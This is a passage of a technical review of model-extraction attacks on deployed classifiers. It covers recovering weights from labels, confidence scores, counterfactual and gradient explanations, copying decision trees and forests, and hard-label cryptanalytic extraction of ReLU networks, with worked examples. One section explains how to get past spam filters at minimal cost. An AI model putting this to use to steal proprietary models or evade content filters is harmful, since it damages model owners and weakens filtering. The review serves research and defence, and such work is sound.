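Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's attack on logistic regression models, the type the lender uses. When the models returned only labels, the attack took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. When the API also returned confidence scores, they needed one-fiftieth as many queries, or about 41 on average, because each score gives an equation for the parameters.

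An attacker can also train a copy of the classifier instead of measuring its weights one by one. In this method, called adaptive retraining, the attacker splits the query budget into rounds. In the first round, they query the target with random inputs and train a copy on the answers. In each later round, they choose new inputs along the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain, send them to the target, and retrain the copy on everything collected so far.

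Suppose that after one round against the target 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, the copy's boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2.5. The attacker queries two points on it. At (2, 0.5) the target's score is 1, so the answer is yes, and at (0.5, 2) the score is −0.5, so the answer is no. The true boundary must therefore cross the copy's between these points, and retraining will tilt the copy's boundary to fit. If both answers had been yes, the copy would have been labeling too many points in that area no, and its boundary would have needed to shift.

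This produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs, using 827 queries on average. Adaptive retraining did better than Lowd and Meek's attack when few queries were allowed, and worse once there were enough for a line search along every feature. One would expect this, because an attacker who runs out of queries partway through the line searches knows nothing about the remaining features, while each round of retraining can improve all the weights at once.

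### Where line searches break down

A line search needs features that the attacker can vary smoothly and separately, but there is no midpoint between a message that contains the word "free" and one that doesn't. Lowd and Meek prove that with yes/no features it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature ever affects the answer. The reason is again the subset-sum problem. For example, a form's boxes might be worth whole numbers of points, except for one worth half a point, and the total must exceed 17. The half-point box then matters only when the other ticked boxes add up to exactly 17. The effect on copying is limited, because an attacker who wrongly ignores such a box will go wrong only on the rare forms where it decides the answer.

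Hidden processing can also make Lowd and Meek's attack fail, because the attack needs to change one feature at a time. Many services use one-hot encoding to turn a category into several numerical features. Marital status with four possible values becomes four features, one set to 1 and the others to 0. The model may be linear in these features, but a customer who can only pick a status from a list can't raise one of them alone. Adaptive retraining needs only inputs the service accepts, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no major difference in its accuracy when they restricted it to such inputs.

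With more than two classes, a segment may cross several boundaries, and a flip from class A to class B gives information only about the difference between those two classes' scores. Lowd and Meek's attack doesn't apply here, even though each piece of the boundary is flat. On softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues again did best with adaptive retraining, reaching over 99.9% agreement with 100 queries per parameter, or 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the largest model. Training the copy on points found by line searches was no better than training it on random inputs, possibly because the searches were spread over too many boundaries.

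Some curved boundaries become flat after a change of features. Plotting x₁² against x₂², for example, turns the circle x₁² + x₂² = 4 into a straight line. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel has a flat boundary in a space of powers and products of the original features. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker can run the line searches in that space. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that the attacker must check that each query corresponds to a real input. If the features are x and x², no input produces the point (1, 5), because x = 1 makes x² = 1.

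With a radial-basis kernel, another common choice, the transformed space has infinitely many dimensions, so the attacker has to retrain. Tramèr and colleagues got over 99% agreement with 2,050 queries on average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then cut the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 224 by drawing random inputs, scoring them with the copy, and sending only the one closest to the copy's boundary. Part of that saving came from accepting lower accuracy, which fell on three of the four datasets. On the breast cancer data, they used 119 queries instead of 1,101, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.4%.

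Random queries worked almost as well as adaptively chosen ones against the neural networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested. With 108,200 queries per network on average, the copies agreed with the target on 99.2% of test data and 98.2% of uniformly drawn inputs.

### Evading a filter without copying it

Lowd and Meek focused more on getting past a classifier at the lowest cost than on copying it. Suppose the running example is a filter that blocks every input it classifies as yes, and the attacker's preferred input is (2, 2), which scores 4. The attacker can get it through by lowering x₁ by 1.33 or x₂ by 2. If both changes cost the same per unit, changing only x₁ has the lowest cost. In general, when the total cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the lowest-cost way past a linear filter is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. The attacker therefore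 needs to know the weights only well enough to identify that feature.

For yes/no features, they give a method that doesn't require learning the weights. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and works back towards the spam they want to send. At each step, the attacker undoes a difference from that spam, or replaces two differences with one, if the message still gets through. When neither step is possible, the message differs from the spam in at most twice as many features as the minimum needed.

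Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker typically had to change 23 words to get past one filter and 10 to get past the other. The number of changes was within 17% of the minimum in over half the runs and never more than 50% above it. The attack took a median of 261,000 queries against the first filter and 119,000 against the second. When the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict. Each query was a test email, so a real spammer would have to send thousands of them to their own account.

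Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended this idea to curved boundaries in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). They consider classifiers for which one of the two answers covers a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. An example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. Copying such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. But if the attacker measures the size of a change to an input as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, finding a change that gets past the boundary and is close to the smallest possible takes only polynomially many queries.

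One attack keeps a lower and an upper bound on the smallest change to an input that evades the classifier, and repeatedly narrows the gap between them. Even for linear classifiers, this takes fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's approach. The attacker can stop while many classifiers still fit the answers, as soon as one input evades each of them with close to the smallest change possible.

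## What more do confidence scores and explanations give away?

An attacker who sees only hard labels has to spend most of their queries searching for the boundary, because a label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. For a linear classifier, a confidence score also shows how far away the boundary is, so the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

### From a score to an equation

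A logistic regression model like the lender's, with weights w and constant b, turns the logit z = w·x + b into the confidence score p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function, the sigmoid, never gives two values of z the same score, so anyone can reverse it:

w·x + b = ln(p/(1 − p))

The attacker chose the input x and received the confidence score p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias b. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them.

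Suppose the classifier with the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 now returns confidence scores, and the attacker sends three queries:

| Query | Confidence score | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00247 | −6 | b = −6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | w₁ + b = −3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2. The attack with hard labels took 23 queries on the same classifier and found only the approximate ratios of the parameters, whereas the scores also reveal their scale. All three queries are on the same side of the boundary, so with hard labels the attacker would have received "no" three times and still not known where the boundary was.

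The queries must be independent. If the third had been (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the attacker could have predicted its logit of 0 from the first two answers and would have learned nothing about w₂. When a query is informative, a score given to six decimal places can provide up to 20 bits, compared with one for a label, because it has about a million possible values.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores to extract logistic regression models with 41 queries on average. The largest model took 113. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than a billionth on average. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch. The number of queries needed depends on how many features the model has, not on the amount of training data.

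### More classes and hidden layers

A softmax model with c classes and d features has d weights and a constant for each class, or c(d + 1) parameters in total. Tramèr and colleagues treated the model's scores as a system of non-linear equations, which they solved by adjusting a copy's parameters until its scores matched the target's. This took about one query per parameter. They trained a model with 64 features and ten classes to recognise handwritten digits on Amazon's service, then extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents. The copy agreed with the target on all tested inputs.

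They could probably have used far fewer. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax scores is the difference between the two classes' logits:

ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j

This is linear in the parameters, so each query to the digit model gives nine independent linear equations. If the scores are precise enough, 65 queries determine all the differences between the classes' weights, and softmax scores depend on nothing else.

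For the digit model, Tramèr and colleagues had switched off Amazon's default processing, which sorts each numerical feature into bins and gives each bin its own weight. With the default on, they first had to find the bin edges using line searches, since the score jumps when a value crosses an edge. Amazon also set any feature the customer left out to zero, so they could fill in one feature at a time and get equations with a single unknown. Extracting a model that predicts income from census data (the Adult dataset) took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

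A neural network with a hidden layer gives equations that no logarithm makes linear. Tramèr and colleagues trained one with 20 hidden units and five classes on the Adult data, this time to predict race. It had 2,225 parameters, and they again fitted a copy to the scores:

| Queries | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
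| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Success isn't guaranteed here, because the fitting can get stuck at parameters that match the scores only roughly. Extra queries helped in practice. Across all the multiclass datasets tested, extracting networks of this kind took an average of 5,410 queries to exceed 99.9% fidelity. With only hard labels, 108,200 queries achieved just 99.2% fidelity on test data.

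Scores can also expose the training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, computes its scores by comparing the input with stored training examples, so these examples are among the unknowns in the equations. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits, solved for all the unknowns together, and recovered recognisable versions of the stored images. None of the services they examined offered this type of model.

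### Decision trees: the score as a fingerprint

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether the applicant's income is above 40. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which determines the output. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence score. The score doesn't change smoothly with the input, so there is no equation to solve, but it does identify the leaf if no other leaf has the same label and score.

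Suppose a lender's decision tree returns "approve" with a score of 0.83 for an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10. The attacker varies only the income and finds, by repeated halving, that the answer stays the same between 40 and 60. They do the same for debt, where the answer stays the same up to 15, and now know one leaf completely. An applicant with an income of 61 falls into a different leaf, which the attacker maps next, and so on until no new leaves turn up. If the tree returned only labels, this would often fail, because neighbouring leaves can both return "approve" and the attacker would see no change between them.

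Tramèr and colleagues tried this on BigML's service with a tree trained on German credit records, which had 26 leaves, two of them with the same label and score. They recovered the exact tree with 1,722 queries, then cut this to 1,150 by exploiting the way BigML handled incomplete inputs. When the tree reached a question about a feature left blank, BigML returned the label and score for that point and named the feature. An attacker could submit an empty query to learn which feature the tree tested first, then work down the tree one level at a time.

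When several leaves share a score, the tree has some protection against the basic attack. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The attack missed many of the splits, and the copy agreed with the target on only 86.4% of uniformly drawn inputs. Tramèr and colleagues still got full agreement by sending incomplete inputs, using 4,013 queries.

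### What a counterfactual explanation reveals

Some services also explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes an input close to the customer's own that would have received the other decision. For example, a declined applicant might learn that $10,000 more in income would have been enough.

This input is at the boundary or just across it, so the customer gets for free what a line search would have found. If it is the nearest such input in ordinary straight-line distance, it shows the boundary's direction too. In the running example, the nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is about (1.38, 0.92). The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the boundary must pass through (1.38, 0.92) at a right angle to the segment from (0, 0). Only one line does:

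1.38x₁ + 0.92x₂ = 1.38² + 0.92²

Apart from rounding, this is 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 6, so the attacker has found the whole boundary with one query. Since the classifier answered no at (0, 0), the attacker also knows which side is yes. As with hard labels, the attacker still can't learn the scale of the parameters, because doubling them all wouldn't move the nearest point.

Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual is enough for a linear classifier with any number of features, provided that the service measures distance with a differentiable norm (one with no corners). Straight-line distance qualifies, but the sum of the changes to each feature does not. By that sum, the nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is (2, 0), because reaching the boundary takes a change of 2 in x₁ alone or 3 in x₂ alone. The attacker learns one boundary point and that x₁ has at least as much weight as x₂, but many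 lines fit both facts. A second query at (0, 1) returns (1.33, 1), and the two points determine the line.

For this kind of distance, Otto and colleagues show that one more counterfactual than there are features is enough, unless the first query falls exactly on the boundary. They recommend such distances because these protect privacy better, but the gain is modest. A model with 100 features would take 101 queries, compared with about 1,000 for a line search along every feature.

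Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin. An applicant who follows ordinary counterfactual advice exactly ends up at the boundary, where a small drop in income would reverse the decision. With a margin of 0.5, the advice for (0, 0) becomes about (1.80, 1.20). An attacker who knows the margin can step back 0.5 towards (0, 0) and draw the same line as before. Otto and colleagues count one label query for every robust counterfactual, which doubles the total, and conclude that robustness adds a layer of privacy. The added privacy is small, since a service that explains a decision will normally have told the customer the decision anyway. An attacker who doesn't know the margin can request counterfactuals for one input on each side of the boundary. With straight-line distance, the two robust counterfactuals are equally far from the boundary on opposite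 sides, so the boundary is halfway between them.

These results assume that the counterfactuals are exact, that every feature can take any value, and that the advice can include changes to all of them. Real explanations often come from approximate methods, and a lender can't advise an applicant to change their age.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

Counterfactuals can also reveal things that are nearly impossible to find by guessing. If the login page with its million possible passwords returned the nearest accepted input after each wrong guess, a single wrong guess would reveal the password.

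Such an explanation in effect answers an equivalence query in which the attacker proposes that every input gets the same answer as theirs.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly. They start with a box that contains all possible inputs, query its centre, and ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box. In their example, the box is a square with sides from 0 to 1. The centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must split on the second feature at 0.4. They cut the box in two there and repeat the procedure in each part. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, so they stop splitting it. When no boxes are left to split, the copy is functionally equivalent to the target, and the attacker knows this for certain.

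The method also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because the combined boundary still consists of flat pieces at right angles to the axes. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 100 trees with about 130 queries on average. The forests had nearly 7,000 nodes, but many were redundant. Their version of COMPAS also has only five features, three of them yes/no, which limits how complicated any boundary can be. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of splits on each feature, so a model with ten features and ten splits on each could take on the order of ten billion queries.

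The attack also requires the service to return the truly nearest counterfactuals and to search within whatever box the attacker specifies. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies extraction from other kinds of explanation, calls such a service a restricted counterfactual oracle and does not use one. A service that returned only the nearest counterfactual overall would keep revealing the same nearby piece of the boundary. Letting customers specify which changes are realistic for them would make the service more useful to applicants, but it would also help this attacker.

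### Training a copy on counterfactuals

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and each exact counterfactual gives the attacker a small flat piece of it. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the segment from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. If the inputs that get a yes form a convex region, the attacker can enclose it with these flat pieces. The expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), or faster, for n random queries and d features. Doubling the number of queries halves the error with three features, but with 21 features, halving it can take about a thousand times as many queries.

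A more practical attack is to train a copy on the queries and the counterfactuals together, but the obvious way of doing this misplaces the boundary. Suppose a lender approves credit scores of 613 and above. It declines an applicant with a score of 500 and explains that 613 would have been enough. If the attacker's training method treats 613 as an ordinary approved example, it will tend to put the cut-off midway between the two scores, at about 557. The copy will then approve applicants with scores from 557 to 612, whom the lender would decline. Dissanayake and Dutta call this decision boundary shift. It is worst when only declined applicants get explanations, which is also the most natural arrangement because approved applicants rarely ask for one.

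Their remedy is to tell the training method that counterfactuals are special. The copy should give each of them a confidence score of about 50%, the value at the boundary. They penalise the copy if its score is lower but not if it is higher, because an imperfect explanation may lie some way inside the approved region. They tested this on small neural networks with 400 queries each and explanations for declined inputs only:

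| Dataset | Fidelity on test data, counterfactuals as ordinary examples | Fidelity on test data, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit card default) | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 91% | 96% |

On uniformly drawn inputs, the gains were smaller on three of the four datasets, at one to two percentage points. On the fourth, Adult, fidelity rose from 84% to 91%.

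Approximate counterfactuals can be more useful than exact ones for training a copy. When Khouna and colleagues trained copies of trees on counterfactuals as ordinary examples, approximate ones usually gave higher fidelity than the true nearest ones. They attribute this to variety, since the approximate counterfactuals weren't all right next to the boundary. Exactness helps only if the attack uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists, as their box method does.

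### Gradients as explanations

A gradient explanation lists how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each feature. For an image classifier, it is often shown as a map of the pixels that mattered most. In the running example, the gradient of the logit is (3, 2) everywhere, so one explanation gives both weights. If the service instead returns the gradient of the confidence score, the gradient at (0, 0) is about (0.0074, 0.0049). Dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the score of 0.00247, gives (3, 2) again. The score also gives the constant, so the attacker gets all three parameters from a single query.

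An attacker who gets only scores can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, which takes d + 1 queries for d features. A gradient explanation provides the whole gradient in one answer. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of gradient queries needed to learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer doesn't depend on the number of features. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, the 2018 method takes on the order of h log h gradient queries for h hidden units, under certain independence assumptions, while an attacker who gets only labels would need at least on the order of dh queries.

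The same review reports that in their experiments on handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold, and the target accuracy was lower.

### The duty to explain

Milli and colleagues see a tension between keeping a model secret and explaining it. Khouna and colleagues add that the law may decide which takes priority, and cite the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. They regard counterfactuals as a natural way to meet such requirements, because a counterfactual tells declined applicants what they could change. But Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. It doesn't require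 anyone to offer exact nearest counterfactuals through a public API, and the strongest attacks depend on those.

The conflict is sharper for lenders. Otto and colleagues point out that banks often face restrictions on non-linear models because regulators want decisions that people can follow. A bank that complies by using a linear model and explains a refusal with an exact nearest counterfactual may reveal its whole boundary to the first applicant it turns down.

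## Can yes/no answers reveal the weights of a neural network?

If a bank replaced its linear model with a ReLU neural network, the decision boundary would have bends, each at a place where a hidden unit switches on or off. If the bank returned only "approve" or "decline", without a score or explanation, an attacker would have to locate the bends from those answers alone. An attacker who finds enough bends can work out the weights of the units that cause them.

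### Why the boundary bends

A hidden unit in a ReLU network is active when its output is above zero, and the inputs at which it switches between active and inactive form its activation boundary. Within a region that no activation boundary crosses, the same units stay active, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The decision boundary is therefore flat inside each region and can change direction only where it crosses an activation boundary.

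Take a network with two inputs that answers yes when |x₁| + max(x₂, 0) is greater than 1. It has three hidden units. Two of them compute |x₁|, which equals max(x₁, 0) + max(−x₁, 0), and the third computes max(x₂, 0). Each quarter of the plane has its own straight piece of boundary:

| Region | Active units | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | max(x₁, 0) and max(x₂, 0) | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
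| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | max(−x₁, 0) and max(x₂, 0) | −x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | max(x₁, 0) | x₁ = 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | max(−x₁, 0) | x₁ = −1 |

On a graph, the boundary looks like a house without a floor, with two vertical walls and a pointed roof. It bends at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the walls meet the roof and the third unit switches, and at the top of the roof, (0, 1), where the other two units switch.

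An attacker who knows that the bends at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) come from the same unit can draw a line through them. The line is x₂ = 0, the unit's activation boundary, so the unit has no weight on x₁, some weight on x₂ and a bias of zero. The size of the weight doesn't matter, since hidden units can be rescaled, but its sign determines whether the unit is active above the line or below it. The two points can't settle this, because

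max(x₂, 0) = x₂ + max(−x₂, 0)

A network whose unit is active below the line can therefore have exactly the same decision boundary, as long as its other units supply the extra x₂.

### Finding a bend

At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented an attack that recovers weights from these bends using only hard labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe how it finds them. On the example, the search could go like this:

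1. The attacker finds one input of each class, such as (0, −3) for no and (2, −3) for yes. Repeated halving between them leads to the boundary point (1, −3).
2. They find a second boundary point close by, such as (1, −2.9). The two points show which way the wall runs.
3. They follow the wall upwards, testing one input slightly to the left of it and one slightly to the right. At (1, −1) the answers still differ. At (1, 0.5) both are yes, so the boundary must have turned away somewhere in between. Halving again gives the bend at (1, 0).
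4. They look for the boundary again just past the bend and find that it now follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

With more inputs, the attacker must measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of the bend. They step slightly off the boundary and use a line search to find how much they must change each feature to get back to it. A feature that must change twice as much has half the weight. The list of relative weights is the normal, a vector at right angles to that piece of boundary. In the example, the normal is (1, 0) for the right-hand wall and (1, 1) for the roof next to it. For an image with 784 pixels, the attacker needs about 784 line searches on each side of every bend.

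### Grouping the bends

The attacker doesn't know which unit caused which bend. With three inputs, the pieces of the decision boundary are flat panels, and two neighbouring panels meet along a straight crease. The activation boundary of a unit in the first hidden layer is a plane that contains every crease the unit causes. Two creases from different units usually don't lie in a common plane, so the attacker compares the creases pair by pair and groups those that do. The plane through each group gives a unit's weights and bias up to sign. With 784 inputs, the creases have 782 dimensions, but the test works the same way.

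The test can also produce false matches. Two creases at the edges of the same panel lie in one plane, which is the plane of the panel itself. In the two-input example, this happens if the attacker pairs the bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The line through them, x₁ + x₂ = 1, is one side of the roof and not the activation boundary of any unit. The attacker can discard this candidate because it coincides with part of the decision boundary they have already measured.

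### Settling the sign

On the side of a bend where the unit is inactive, its weights have no effect on the decision boundary. On the active side, they add a term to the normal:

active-side normal = inactive-side normal + β × (the unit's weights)

Here β depends on how strongly the unit affects the choice between the two classes. In the example, (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), so the unit is active in the roof. But the attacker could equally write (1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1) and conclude that it is active in the wall, so they need more information to tell which is right.

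Carlini and colleagues try to determine on which side of a bend a unit is active by following the decision boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. On the active side, movement changes the unit's output and affects later layers, so the next switch tends to come sooner. The shorter distance counts as a vote for the active side. A reliable result takes about 100 votes in the first layer and about 1,000 in later ones. Following the boundary also takes many queries, because the attacker must measure a new normal every time they cross the activation boundary of an earlier unit.

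*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaces the walk with a calculation on the bends already collected, so it takes no further queries. The calculation uses the cosine of the angle between each normal and the unit's weight vector. The cosine is 0 when the vectors are at a right angle and 1 or −1 when they are parallel. In the example, the weight vector is (0, 1) or (0, −1). Either way, the squared cosine is 0 for the wall and 0.5 for the roof, so the roof is the active side.

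Real networks give a less clear-cut result, because other active units contribute to both normals. The cosine on the inactive side is then scattered around zero, and the cosine on the active side is scattered more widely because of the extra term. The attacker averages the difference between the squared cosines over many bends. Ito and colleagues estimate how many this takes for a layer of d units, half of them active. After a correction for directions that many units share, the cosine has a variance of about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the squares differ by 4/d on average, and the variance of that difference is

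2 × (2/d)² + 2 × (6/d)² = 80/d²

The average over N bends is then √N × 4/√80 standard errors above zero, which reaches three at N = 45. The width d cancels out, so a wide layer requires no more bends per unit than a narrow one.

They tested this on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. With 50 bends per unit, their method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers. With the same bends, the walking method got 337 right, and in the fifth layer it did barely better than chance. Fifty bends are too few for the walking method, so this mainly shows that the new method needs less data. Both methods also started with exact bends and the exact weights of the earlier layers, which a real attacker would not have.

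A second check corrected the four remaining errors. On the side of a bend where a unit is inactive, the boundary's normal must be a combination of the weights of the other active units. In the example, the only other active unit near (1, 0) is max(x₁, 0), with weights (1, 0). The wall's normal is a multiple of these weights and the roof's is not, so the unit must be inactive on the wall. This check can determine the sign from a single bend. It always applies in the first layer of a network with 784 inputs and 128 units, because the weights of the 127 other units can't combine to produce every possible direction. In later layers, the attacker first has to know which units are active at the bend.

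### Moving to the next layer

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input. If a, b and c are the outputs of the three units in the example, the decision boundary is the flat plane a + b + c = 1. It bends only when drawn in terms of x₁ and x₂.

The activation boundaries of second-layer units change direction in the input space wherever a first-layer unit switches, but they are flat in terms of the first layer's outputs. The attacker therefore expresses the remaining bends in terms of those outputs and repeats the grouping and the sign test, layer by layer, until only the output layer is left.

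As with linear classifiers, hard labels can't reveal the scale of the logits. With several classes, they also can't reveal any amount added equally to every class's logit.

### From logits to hard labels

Cryptographers became interested in this problem because a neural network resembles a block cipher, a standard method of encryption. Both alternate linear and non-linear steps, and in both cases the attacker chooses inputs to try to recover a secret. According to Ito and colleagues, the network is easier to attack because changing one bit of a cipher's input significantly alters its non-linear steps, while a ReLU network behaves linearly under small enough changes to its input.

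The first attacks used logits. Jagielski and colleagues extracted networks with one hidden layer this way, and at the Crypto conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented a method for any number of layers. An attacker who sees logits can find a unit's activation boundary anywhere, by computing

f(x + s) + f(x − s) − 2f(x)

for a small step s. This is zero where the network is linear and usually non-zero where a unit switches. In the example, the logit is |x₁| + max(x₂, 0) − 1. At (0.5, 0), a step of 0.1 along x₂ gives −0.4 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.1, so a unit switches there. A step along x₁ gives zero, so the unit has no weight on x₁. The input (0.5, 0) is well inside the house, where an attacker with hard labels would have received "no" all three times.

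The 2020 attack took exponential time because it guessed the signs. At Eurocrypt 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented an attack that takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size. Until then, hard labels had looked like a defence, and Chen, Dong and colleagues point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the papers on all the main logit attacks had described them as one.

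"Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (Asiacrypt 2024) showed that yes/no answers, or hard labels, are in principle enough to extract a network's parameters, though its attack takes exponential time. A network with n hidden units has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, and boundary points from n + 1 particular combinations reveal all the parameters. The attacker can collect boundary points but can't tell which combination each one belongs to, so they build many candidate networks and filter out the wrong ones. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers, the attack takes on the order of d × 2^n × log2(1/e) queries at a precision of e, and n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps of computation. The factor 2^n is about a thousand for 10 hidden units and about 2 × 10^19 for 64.

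In experiments, the attack extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. This was feasible because the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, not the number of parameters, and a network with many inputs can have many parameters but few hidden units. The attack requires the network to have a single output, so it works only with two classes.

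Carlini and colleagues' 2025 attack reduced the theoretical running time to polynomial and allowed more than two classes. However, their experiments on trained networks used the networks' internals to compute normals and detect switches. They also left out the time needed to group the bends. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes their explanation that comparing a million bends pair by pair would have taken "weeks of computation".

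The 2026 paper makes the grouping much faster. One of its two methods uses only the four normals on either side of two bends. If the same unit caused both bends, the two normals at each bend differ by a multiple of that unit's weights, once their lengths are adjusted. The four normals then span only three dimensions, which is quick to check. The other method estimates the direction of a unit's weights from each bend separately and groups the bends whose estimates are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this cut the grouping time from 847 hours to about a minute.

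Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used labels alone. They designed the target network to suit the attack. It had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. They chose orthogonal weight vectors and adjusted the biases so that each unit was active for about half of the sampled inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that these choices make the signs much easier to recover than in a trained network.

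### Is the attack really polynomial?

Jagielski and colleagues' theorem about networks that output zero almost everywhere shows that no efficient attack can work on every network. The 2025 attack avoids this limit by assuming that the attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. Ito and colleagues dispute this assumption for deep networks in their 2025 paper.

To find a bend for a unit, the attacker usually needs one input that activates it and another that doesn't. If a unit is active with probability p, two random inputs differ in this way with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a unit active half the time, but 2 in a million for a unit that is inactive once in a million inputs. Ito and colleagues collected a million bends in trained networks and found that a unit's share of them was roughly proportional to this probability.

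They then looked at the least changeable units in 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The probability that a layer's least changeable units switched fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to see one switch rises exponentially. Some units may never switch. Units in deeper layers receive only the outputs of earlier ReLU units, which are never negative, so a unit with positive weights and a positive bias is active for every input.

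An attacker can ignore a unit that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing. A unit that is always active does contribute, but it never causes a bend, so the attacker can't recover its weights in the usual way. To test the effect of ignoring such a unit, Ito and colleagues left one out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't change the target's width. The error also carries over into later layers.

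Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers such a unit through the next layer. Suppose an always-active unit computes u = a + 2b + 1, where a and b are outputs of the previous layer, and a unit in the next layer switches when 3u + c = 13, where c is the output of another unit in the same layer as u. Substituting for u gives

3a + 6b + c = 10

The attacker can compute a, b and c, so they can fit this flat boundary to the next unit's bends. The coefficients 3 and 6 show that the hidden unit's weights on a and b are in the ratio 1 to 2. The attacker can't separate the scale of these weights from the factor of 3, but they need only the product to build the copy.

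Whether the attack is polynomial depends partly on how exact a copy the attacker wants. Exact functional equivalence can take exponentially many queries if some unit switches extremely rarely, and it may be impossible if the attacker never sees the switch. But if a unit is inactive on only one input in a billion, treating it as always active will cause errors on at most one in a billion inputs from the same distribution. Cross-layer extraction gives up exactness on those rare inputs in exchange for almost perfect fidelity on the others.

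The exponential decline was measured on two datasets, and other networks may behave differently. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported finding no always-active units in their network, and Carlini and colleagues described such units as rare. Ito and colleagues also found none in their 2026 experiments, which used much smaller networks.

### Copying a trained network from labels alone

Those 2026 experiments are, to the knowledge of Ito and colleagues, the first complete extraction of trained, deep ReLU networks from hard labels without any access to their internals. They trained four networks with 784 inputs, ten classes and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs:

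| Target | Bends collected | Queries | Time to recover weights up to sign | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 1 hour 6 minutes | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

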